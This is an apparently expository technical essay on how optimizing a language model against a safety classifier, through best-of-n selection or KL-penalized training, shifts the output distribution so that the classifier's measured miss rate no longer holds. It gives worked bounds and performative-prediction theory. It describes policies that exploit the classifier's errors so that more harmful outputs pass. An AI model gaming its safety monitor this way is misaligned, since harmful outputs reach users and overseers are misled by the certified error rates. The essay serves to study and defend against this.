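# Performative distribution shift: what happens to a classifier's error bound when a system is optimized against it

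## What does a classifier's measured error rate promise?

A safety classifier is a learned model that scores another AI system's outputs for safety. Developers use such classifiers as filters, so that only outputs scoring above a threshold reach the user. To learn how often the filter fails, a developer runs it on a fixed set of labeled outputs and counts the errors. The developer may then use the same classifier to improve the system it guards, either by training the system to score well or by keeping only its best-scoring outputs. From then on, the outputs that reach the classifier depend on the classifier itself, and the old error count describes a distribution of outputs that the system no longer produces. This is an example of performative distribution shift, in which using a model changes the data it is applied to.

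The running example is a language model that answers users' prompts, called the base policy and written π0. (A policy is any system that produces an output for each prompt; the probabilities it gives to the possible outputs describe it completely.) A classifier scores each output from 0 (almost surely harmful) to 1 (almost surely safe), passes those that score 0.8 or above, and blocks the rest. The developer samples 3,000 prompts from real traffic, draws one output for each from the base policy, and has experts label the outputs. These labelled outputs are the calibration data, and they played no part in training the classifier or picking the threshold. The experts find 60 harmful outputs (2%), all of which the classifier blocked.

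### Two miss rates

A miss is a harmful output that the classifier passes. From here on, "miss rate" on its own means misses as a share of all outputs, written q for the base policy. Guardrail papers often report misses as a share of harmful items only. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, for instance, work with the probability that a guardrail passes an input given that the input is malicious. A simple product connects the two:

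q = (share of outputs that are harmful) × (miss rate among harmful outputs)

The miss rate on harmful outputs can be much higher than q, the share of all outputs that are harmful and get past the classifier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, passed 1,520 of 5,761 harmful prompts, or 26%. Suppose a classifier misses harmful outputs at that rate. If 2% of a policy's outputs are harmful, q is about 0.53%, or some 5,300 misses per million outputs. If only one output in a thousand is harmful, the same classifier misses about 264 per million. Dividing the 1,520 by all the prompts in the test, including harmless ones, gives 24%, but that figure doesn't apply to real traffic, which has a much smaller share of harmful prompts than the test's nine-tenths. *How Should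 AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same correction for language models, multiplying each model's failure rate in a category of harm by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

Claims about the whole system should use q. If a developer knows that q is at most 0.1% and serves a million outputs a day, they can say that users receive at most about 1,000 harmful outputs a day on average. Knowing that the classifier misses 5% of harmful outputs isn't enough to calculate such a limit without also measuring how many outputs are harmful. q is the product of the miss rate and the fraction of outputs that are harmful, and optimization can change both, not necessarily in the same direction.

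### From no misses to a bound

A classifier with a nonzero miss rate q can still record zero misses in 3,000 outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n outputs is (1 − q)^n. This chance shrinks as q grows, so the developer can rule out every q for which it falls below 5%. Setting (1 − q)^3000 = 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%, so the 95% upper bound on q is about 0.1%.

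By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n when n trials produce no events, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no catastrophic vascular injury. Depending on the size of the series, those records were compatible with true rates from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, only bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean trials.

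If there are misses, the Clopper–Pearson bound replaces the rule of three. It is the largest miss rate q that would still have a 5% chance of producing as few misses as were observed, or fewer. Three misses in 3,000, a raw rate of 0.1%, give an upper bound of about 0.26%. Papers differ in whether they put the whole 5% on the upper end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which at 95% confidence would give an upper bound of 0.12% for zero misses in 3,000. It also holds the prompt fixed and samples only the model's answers, so its bound applies to one prompt, not to a stream of traffic.

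The same calibration data give a much looser bound on the miss rate among harmful outputs, because they include only 60 such outputs. With zero misses in 60, the upper bound is 4.9%.

Conformal methods use the calibration data to set the threshold. Suppose the developer replaces the 0.8 threshold with the highest score that any of the 60 harmful calibration outputs received, and passes only outputs that score above it. A new output can then be a miss only if it is harmful and outscores all 60. Among the 3,000 calibration outputs and the new one, at most one can be a harmful output that outscores every other harmful output. If the 3,001 outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same however they are reordered, the new output is that one with probability at most 1/3,001, or 0.033%. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction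 Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version of the proof, which assumes only exchangeability.

The 0.033% is lower than the 0.1%, but it is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and a particular set can give a higher error rate. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that with 500 calibration points and a target error of 10%, there is a 48% chance of drawing a set whose threshold has a true error rate above 10%. The 95% bound limits this risk, because at most one calibration set in twenty produces a bound below the true rate.

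### What carries the bound

All of these figures hold only if future outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Jawad and colleagues formally assume that their calibration attacks are independent draws from the distribution of attacks the guardrail will face.

The independence assumption would fail if, for example, the developer had drawn ten outputs for each of 300 prompts. Outputs to the same prompt would tend to be harmful together, so the 3,000 labels would hold less information than 3,000 independent ones. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 outputs hold about as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles to 0.19%. This correction is a rule of thumb,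 as Kaur notes; an exact interval needs a model of the clustering. More labels or better sampling would fix the problem.

Collecting more labels from the base policy doesn't correct for a change of distribution. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the harm is in outputs that are very rare in testing but make up nearly all of deployment. The test then finds no harm and deployment is disastrous, even though the bound was correct for the test distribution. Without some assumption that relates the two distributions, a clean test places no upper limit on the deployed harm rate. Optimizing a policy against the classifier deliberately changes the distribution, so we need to know what kind of change it makes.

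### Best-of-n, and how to measure a shift

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n outputs from the base policy for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Even with n = 16, the kept output has a 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, chance of being in the top 1% of the base policy's scores, compared with 1% for a single draw.

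*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example that is useful for measuring such shifts. The base policy has two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and one scores higher. Best-of-four returns the lower-scoring output only if all four draws produce it, so its probability falls to 1/16 and the other's rises to 15/16. In a second, contrasting shift, a rare kind of output rises from 0.01% to 1% and everything else shrinks in proportion.

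All three common distance measures compare the new policy π with π0. Two of them use the density ratio, π(y)/π0(y), which is how many times as likely an output y is under π as under π0. In the coin-like case, the ratio is 1.875 for the better output and 0.125 for the worse. In the rare case, it reaches 100.

Total variation is half the sum of |π(y) − π0(y)| over all outputs. It equals the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for the same set of outputs. It is 0.44 for best-of-four and 0.0099 for the rare shift.

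KL divergence, KL(π‖π0), is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over outputs drawn from π, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them changes its value. The divergence is 0.46 for best-of-four and 0.036 for the rare shift.

Chi-squared divergence is the average of the squared density ratio over outputs drawn from π0, minus 1. It is 0.77 for best-of-four and 0.98 for the rare shift, so the rare shift is larger by this measure, although it moved only 1% of the probability. Squaring gives a ratio of 100 a lot of weight, and if a classifier misses rare things, the concern is precisely that rare outputs could become a hundred times more likely.

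Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which much of the literature quoted as the KL divergence for best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.46, but the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, while the true value never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable, so that n draws rarely repeat, as is usual with long texts.

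### Training with a KL penalty

The other standard method changes the weights. Training raises the policy's average score but charges it for moving away from the base policy:

maximize (average score under π) − η · KL(π‖π0)

The penalty weight η (many papers write β) sets the price. A large η keeps the policy near π0; a small one lets the score dominate. For each prompt the problem has an exact solution:

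π(y) = π0(y) · exp(score(y)/η) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, we can call it π\* and substitute it into the definition of KL divergence. The objective becomes η log Z − η KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π = π\*. Training a real model only approximates this optimum, but it pushes toward multiplying the old probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score.

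Put numbers into the running example. Suppose that every output is one of four kinds, that the classifier scores all outputs of a kind alike, and that the base policy's true miss rate is 0.05%. (At that rate a clean record in 3,000 outputs has a 22% chance, so the calibration result is unremarkable.) With η = 0.1:

| Kind of output | Score | Share under π0 | exp(score/η) | Share under π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
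| Safe, passes | 0.90 | 90% | 8,103 | 99.80% |
| Safe, blocked | 0.40 | 8% | 55 | 0.06% |
| Harmful, blocked | 0.10 | 1.95% | 2.7 | 0.0007% |
| Harmful, passes | 0.99 | 0.05% | 19,930 | 0.14% |

Training cut harmful outputs from 2% of the total to 0.14%, which is a success by most standards. But the classifier passes nearly all the harmful outputs that remain, and the miss rate rose from 0.05% to 0.14%, above the 0.1% that the developer had certified. The scores in this example are invented, and the result depends on the missed outputs scoring higher than the safe ones. The example doesn't establish how large the rise can be in general.

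Developers train against safety classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using the Qwen3Guard classifier in reinforcement learning for safety on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. For the final safety evaluation, the team used a larger language model and a separate classifier, WildGuard, as judges instead of Qwen3Guard, because a policy can learn to exploit the metric. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes the same problem for reward models, the learned scorers used in such training. A reward model typically learns from the outputs of earlier policies, but training optimizes the current policy on its own outputs, which can drift to where the reward model is less reliable.

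### Why this is covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of a classifier's inputs X changes, but the distribution of the true label Y given X does not. This change alone can break an ordinary statistical guarantee. In an experiment on aircraft wing noise, Tibshirani and colleagues built prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on ordinary test points, but only 82.2% of the time when the test set favoured certain inputs.

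For the safety classifier, X is a prompt together with an output, and Y is whether that output is harmful. Training against the score changes how often the policy writes a given answer, such as a recipe for a toxin, but not whether that answer is harmful. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies the closest analogue, in protein engineering. An engineer fits a model that predicts how well a protein works, then searches for sequences the model rates highly. The search affects which sequences are tested, but not how well each one works. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift because the new inputs depend on the data used to train the model. In performative prediction, the data distribution depends on the model itself, and a distribution map describes that dependence.

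In the protein case, the data that steer the search also calibrate the uncertainty, so the test inputs and the calibration data are not independent. In the running example, for a fixed classifier and threshold, the optimized policy does not depend on the calibration data as long as the developer keeps the 3,000 labelled outputs out of the optimization. The change from π0 to π is then the only difference between the calibration outputs and the future ones.

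That has a useful consequence, which Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the centre of their method. Write p for the miss rate under the optimized policy. If the prompts keep the same distribution, then

p = average over base-policy outputs of [π(y)/π0(y)] × [1 if y is a miss, 0 if not]

The old miss rate q is the same average without the density ratio. So p exceeds q exactly when missed outputs have an average density ratio above 1, in other words when optimization makes them likelier. (The formula also needs the base policy to give some probability to every output that the new one can produce.)

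Users may change what they ask once the system changes, and then the ratio of the two policies no longer accounts for the whole shift. Tang and colleagues keep a separate term for prompts for this reason. The recorded labels may also become less accurate. Covariate shift concerns the true label, but experts record what they believe. If a policy learns to write harmful answers that look harmless to the experts, they will label those answers harmless even though the true label is still harmful.

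## How does performative prediction describe a policy trained against a classifier?

In the running example, the miss rate rose from q to p because the developer trained the policy on the classifier's own scores. Economists had the same problem with forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast causes activity that changes the outcome it describes. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the subject from Morgenstern to the 1950s, when Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. In this sense, a classifier's predictions are private while it only scores a fixed set of labelled outputs, and they become public once a developer trains a policy on the scores.

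*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" is an example of performing an act rather than describing it.

### The distribution map and two kinds of risk

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning. One of its examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank's later data therefore depend on the model it used.

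Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that arises once the model is in use, where a case z consists of features x and an outcome y. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case. Two averages of this loss matter here:

performative risk: PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(θ)

decoupled risk: DPR(φ, θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases from D(φ)

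The decoupled risk judges one model, θ, on data that another model, φ, produced. Any test on data collected before deployment estimates a decoupled risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the two with an identity that is trivially true but useful:

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the loss under current conditions. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the shift in the data, and no amount of data from D(φ) alone is enough to estimate it.

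A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Under certain conditions on the loss and the map, repeated retraining converges to a stable model.

### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. The feature x is +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the prediction shifts the probability of heads. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

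Suppose μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and x = +1 (the other case is its mirror image). If nobody acts on a prediction, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so a model fitted to those data has θ = 0.2. Once that model is in use, the probability of heads rises to 74%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, which raises the probability to 74.8%, and so on. In general, the best model for data produced while a model with parameter φ is in use has θ = μ + εφ. A stable model satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

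The optimum is the model with the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it. That loss is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is minimized at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance in use | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

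The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but they make the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Retraining on the optimal model's data would give θ = 0.267, replacing the best model available with a worse one.

In this version, deployment lowers the first model's loss from 0.21 on the undisturbed coin to 0.194 in use. If we set ε = −0.2 instead, so that outcomes move away from predictions, deployment raises the loss from 0.21 to 0.226. The framework covers both directions, and optimization against a safety classifier can also act in either direction, pushing p below q or above it.

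Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a developer can collect data under the current model, fit the best model to them and see whether it does better than the current one. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected under the model never contradict it, even if a better model exists elsewhere. Stability alone therefore puts no limit on a safety classifier's miss rate.

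### When people respond to the classifier

The special case closest to ours is strategic classification, in which people change their features to win a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school admits children by that number, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

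Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and can then change the input at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so the Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Suppose each book costs 0.02, and the school wants households that had more than 150 books to begin with. If it admits everyone with at least 151, any household with more than 51 will buy enough to get in. If it sets the bar at 250, only households that started with more than 150 will do so. The school can set the right bar because it knows the cost of a book. Hardt and colleagues showed how to learn a near-optimal classifier efficiently when costs have a simple form like this one, but proved that for general costs the problem is computationally intractable (NP-hard).

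Perdomo and colleagues write strategic classification as a distribution map. Each case in D(θ) starts as a person with features x and outcome y, drawn from the original population. The person then replaces x with the x′ that gives the highest utility minus cost, while y stays the same. The Jury's best strategy in the game is then the performatively optimal classifier.

The KL-penalized objective used to train a policy has the same form, with the classifier's score as the utility and η · KL(π‖π0) as the cost. But a person's cost depends on how much that person changes, while the KL penalty depends on the change in the policy's whole distribution, so rare outputs can become much more common with little added penalty. In the running example, training made the missed harmful outputs 2.7 times as common, which accounts for only about 0.001 of the total KL divergence of 0.10.

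### The translation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply the framework to reward models. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward model that has learned from people's preferences.) In their account, a reward model φ induces a distribution D(φ) of prompts and responses, because the responses come from the policy optimized for φ. They call this a version of strategic classification. The same translation works for a safety classifier:

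| Performative prediction | Policy and safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Model θ | The classifier, including its threshold |
| Population that responds | The policy under optimization |
| Response | The training run, or best-of-n selection |
| D(θ) | Prompts and outputs, with true labels, from the policy optimized against θ |
| Loss on one case | 1 for a miss, 0 otherwise |
| Decoupled risk | q, the miss rate under the base policy |
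| Performative risk | p, the miss rate under the optimized policy |

To treat q as a decoupled risk, we need a model φ for which D(φ) is the base policy's distribution. We can use a classifier that gives every output the same score. Training against it leaves the policy at π0, since no change to the policy would improve its score. So q = DPR(φ, θ) and p = PR(θ).

The developer's 0.1% bound therefore applies only to the decoupled risk, whose true value is 0.05%, while users of the trained policy face the performative risk of 0.14%. The bracketed term in the identity is the difference between these two risks, 0.09 percentage points, and the 3,000 labels alone do not bound it.

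Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study a learner in the same position, who sees only data from before the shift but has to pick a classifier that will do well after it. They show that this is impossible if the shift can be arbitrary, so the learner has to know something about how the classifier changes the data.

For a policy, that means knowing the optimization procedure, because D depends on it as well as on the classifier. Consider three ways of using the example's classifier at the same threshold of 0.8:

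- The system redraws once whenever the classifier blocks an output. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a map of this kind, which Mofakhami and colleagues proposed for loan applicants who copy other people's features after a rejection. An output's new probability is its old one times (1 − g + C), where g is its chance of rejection and C is the overall rejection rate. Here C is 9.95%, so the miss rate goes from 0.05% to 0.055%.
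- The developer trains the policy with η = 0.1 on a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for being blocked. The miss rate goes to 0.056%.
- The developer trains on the raw score with the same η, and the miss rate goes to 0.14%.

The raw score does more damage than a pass/fail reward because it rewards the missed outputs (0.99) more than the safe ones (0.90), while a pass/fail reward gives both the same reward.

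If the loss counts only misses, a classifier that blocks everything is both stable and optimal. For stability and optimality to be useful criteria, the developer needs a loss that also penalizes blocking safe outputs. Alternatively, instead of minimizing a loss, they can look for the most permissive classifier whose performative miss rate stays below a chosen limit.

### Frozen, reset or retrained

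How the framework applies depends on what the developer does with the classifier once optimization begins.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer trains the policy against one fixed classifier and releases the result, and the data shift once. The classifier is never retrained, so stability isn't relevant, and the only question is how far p can exceed q. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this kind of shift for reward models and shows that standard RLHF may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data.

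*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that nearly all published error rates for verifiers, the programs that check a model's answers during training, come from fixed sets of outputs. These rates are therefore decoupled risks. The paper cites a verifier that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison is between models of different strength, so it doesn't show the effect of training one model against the verifier. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured how far fixed tests understate the exploitable errors that arise in training.

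A developer can also keep the scores and reset the threshold. If the policy trains on the raw score, training doesn't use the threshold, so changing it doesn't change the policy's outputs. Choosing a threshold from freshly labelled outputs is then an ordinary calibration problem, though it may have no good solution. In the running example, any threshold high enough to block the misses at 0.99 also blocks every safe output. If the reward is instead pass or fail, retraining the policy against a new threshold changes the distribution of its outputs.

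Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with thresholds that do move the data. They start from a threshold so strict that the loss is zero and relax it in steps. At each step they label data collected under the current threshold, and accept a lower one only if three amounts add up to no more than the target:

loss of the new threshold on the current data + allowance for sampling error + τ × (current threshold − new threshold)

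The first amount estimates a decoupled risk, and the last guards against the shift that the new threshold will cause. Suppose the target is 1%, the current threshold is 0.95, and τ is 0.1. A threshold of 0.90 would miss 0.3% of the current outputs, and the sampling allowance is 0.2%. The guard is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, which brings the total to exactly 1%. The developer can therefore lower the threshold to 0.90 but must collect new labels before lowering it further. The method works only if τ exceeds the true rate at which the data respond to the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is typically unknown, and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem.

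The third possibility is to retrain the classifier on the optimized policy's outputs, optimize the policy again, and repeat. A performatively stable classifier would end this cycle. Iterated RLHF, which repeatedly retrains the reward model, follows this pattern.

Retraining the classifier has its own problem. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) describes how optimizing the policy changes the data that developers use to decide whether to replace or refresh the verifier. A refreshed verifier can look fine on the current policy's outputs and yet be worse at catching failures that this policy no longer produces. In the running example, 3,000 outputs from before training contained about 58 harmful ones of the kind that the classifier blocks. After training, 3,000 fresh outputs would contain about four harmful ones that the classifier misses and, most likely, none of the kind it blocks.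 A classifier retrained on the fresh outputs alone would have almost no evidence that the old kind is harmful, and the next policy could return to it. Keeping the old labelled data in the training set would help.

### Where the fit is imperfect

Perdomo and colleagues had in mind a population that the model's owner doesn't control. A bank finds out how borrowers respond by deploying a model and waiting, perhaps for years. An AI developer runs the response as a training job before release, and can draw as many outputs from D(θ) as computing resources allow. The developer can also weaken the response by raising η, which a bank can't do to its customers. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish settings where samples from D(θ) are hard to obtain from those where a simulation produces them easily, and remark that repeated retraining seems practical only with a simulation. A policy under training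 falls between these settings because its outputs are easy to generate but expert labels for them are hard to obtain.

A training run also responds to a classifier more exactly than people do. The basic theory allows people to react to a model's precise parameters, but Kehrenberg and colleagues cite the objection that ordinary people are unlikely to do so. A training run reacts even to differences in score that no person would notice. However, it reacts only to the scores, so two classifiers with different weights but identical scores lead to the same policy if everything else about the run is the same.

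The bank example also differs from strategic classification in that the prediction changes the outcome itself, because higher interest causes defaults. In strategic classification, people change their features but their outcomes stay the same. A child is no better prepared for school after the parents have bought 100 books. The relation between features and labels still changes, because households with 250 books now include many that used to have 160, so the same number of books indicates less than it did before.

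With a policy, the label is a property of the output, so the shift is covariate shift. If training replaces a harmful answer with a refusal, the refusal is actually safe, so training against a classifier can make outputs safer. By contrast, the standard model of strategic classification assumes that the share of unqualified applicants stays fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues also require that the same model always induce the same distribution, but two training runs against the same classifier can produce different policies because their random seeds differ. Wolf and colleagues ran most of their configurations with eight seeds. Even when they started each round from a blend of earlier policies, some runs never recovered from strong overoptimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. One could define D(θ) as the average over seeds, but a developer releases one policy, whose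 miss rate may differ from the average. If nine runs in ten have a miss rate of 0.05% and the tenth has 1%, the average is 0.145%.

Earlier rounds also affect the policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued from the previous round's weights failed to recover after overoptimizing in the second round, while comparable policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to such cases by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the current classifier and the previous distribution. In one of the paper's examples, D(θ) replaces a fixed fraction δ of the old distribution at each step.

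This last example also describes a gradual release in which half of the traffic still on the base policy moves to the optimized one each week. The overall miss rate is about 0.095% after one week and 0.12% after two, and it approaches 0.14%. Even a perfectly accurate audit in the first week would find the system within its 0.1% limit.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data depend in any way on the full history of deployed models. A developer who retrains can avoid most of this dependence on history by starting every round from π0. Runs against the same classifier then differ only in their seed, provided the training settings stay fixed.

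## How far can optimization raise the error above the measured figure?

A developer who optimizes a policy once against a fixed classifier usually knows the old miss rate q and something about how far the policy has moved, because they chose the n in best-of-n or tracked the KL divergence during training. A limit on that shift also limits p.

The main case here is best-of-100 with q = 0.1%, the developer's certified upper bound. (Every bound below rises with q, so an upper limit on q gives a valid upper limit on p.)

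### Three bounds from three measures of distance

The new miss rate p weights each of the base policy's misses by its density ratio. If that ratio never exceeds B, then

p ≤ Bq

For best-of-n, B is n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the density ratio of an output as n·F^(n−1), where F is the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. The factor n is there because any of the n draws can be the output, and F^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Since F is at most 1, the ratio is at most n. With n = 100 and a measured error q of 0.1%, the error p under optimization is at most 10%.

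That bound is nearly exact. Best-of-100 can return a miss only if at least one of the 100 draws is a miss, which has probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. If every miss outscores every other output, p is 9.5%. The 9.5% figure assumes that every prompt has the same 0.1% chance of producing a miss on each draw. If all the misses come from 1% of prompts, and a tenth of the outputs for those prompts are misses, p can't exceed 1%, because the other prompts never produce a miss.

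One proposed design, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, can reach the 10% exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution instead of taking the single best option. If it uses the top 1%, each of those outputs becomes 100 times as likely, and if all the misses are among those outputs, p is 10%.

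The chi-squared bound starts from the difference between the two miss rates:

p − q = average over base-policy outputs of (density ratio − 1) × (miss − q)

Here "miss" is 1 or 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. These are √χ² for the density ratio minus 1, and √(q(1−q)) for the miss indicator minus q. So

p ≤ q + √(χ² · q(1−q))

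*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1). For n = 100, this limit is 49.25, and the bound on p is 22%.

For KL divergence, we sort all outputs into two groups, misses and everything else. Merging outputs into groups never increases the KL divergence between two policies, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. If the full divergence is at most K, then

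kl(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ K

The largest p that satisfies this has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly. For best-of-100, K is log(100) − 0.99, or 3.62 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and p can be as high as 62%.

| Measure | Largest value for best-of-100 | Bound on p | How many times likelier misses are at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
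| Density ratio | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Chi-squared | 49.25 | 22% | 223 |
| KL | 3.62 nats | 62% | 620 |
| Exact worst case | – | 9.5% | 95 |

### Why the KL bound is the loosest

Each bound is the best possible for its own measure. A policy with a KL divergence of 3.62 nats can have a miss rate of 62% if it makes every miss 620 times as likely and makes everything else less likely by the same factor. Best-of-100 can't do this because it never makes anything more than 100 times as likely.

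Even when every miss outscores every other output, only 0.34 of the 3.62 nats of KL divergence from best-of-100 come from shifting probability from other outputs to misses. The rest comes from favouring high scores over low ones within each group, mostly among outputs that aren't misses. The KL bound depends only on the total, so it must hold even if all 3.62 nats came from the shift toward misses. The chi-squared bound has the same weakness, since that shift accounts for only 8.9 of the total chi-squared divergence of 49.25.

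KL does worse than chi-squared because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one kind of output from one in a million to 1%, making it 10,000 times as likely, and makes all other outputs proportionally less likely. The KL divergence is then only 0.08 nats, less than half the best-of-two value, but the chi-squared divergence is 100, which is 300 times the best-of-two value.

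*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines an extreme case, where rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that very high values are rare but not exponentially rare. It proves that for any target average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. That policy's average reward can be enormous while its outputs are no better than the base policy's. This extreme cannot occur with a classifier score between 0 and 1, but many reward models have no upper limit on their scores.

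Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that would get a high reward from Starling 7B, an open reward model. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and gained less than 0.03 in reward. The divergence was so large because the base model gave that string a log-probability of about −1,340, compared with −13.8 for a one-in-a-million output. So a KL penalty protects well against gibberish that the base model essentially never writes, but only weakly against harmful text that it writes occasionally.

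### What a KL penalty allows

In penalized training, the worst case is a classifier that scores every miss 1 and everything else 0. Before rescaling, training multiplies the probability of each miss by e^(1/η) and leaves the rest alone, which gives

p = q·e^(1/η) / (1 − q + q·e^(1/η))

No other assignment of scores between 0 and 1 leads to a higher miss rate at the exact optimum. With q = 0.1%:

| Penalty weight η | e^(1/η) | Miss rate p | KL divergence (nats) |
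|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 6.4 |

The error rises modestly at η = 0.5, but if a developer lowers η to 0.1, the policy produces almost nothing but misses. The KL bound is exact for these policies. At η = 0.135, for example, the KL divergence is 3.62 nats and p is 62%.

The same formula with a chi-squared penalty gives very different results. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out the optimal policy when the penalty is η times half the chi-squared divergence. (For small shifts, half the chi-squared divergence nearly equals the KL divergence, so the two values of η are comparable.) The density ratio becomes

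π(y)/π0(y) = (score(y) − λ)/η, or zero if that is negative

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. In the worst case above, p is 0.3% at η = 0.5 and 1.1% at η = 0.1, compared with 96% under the KL penalty.

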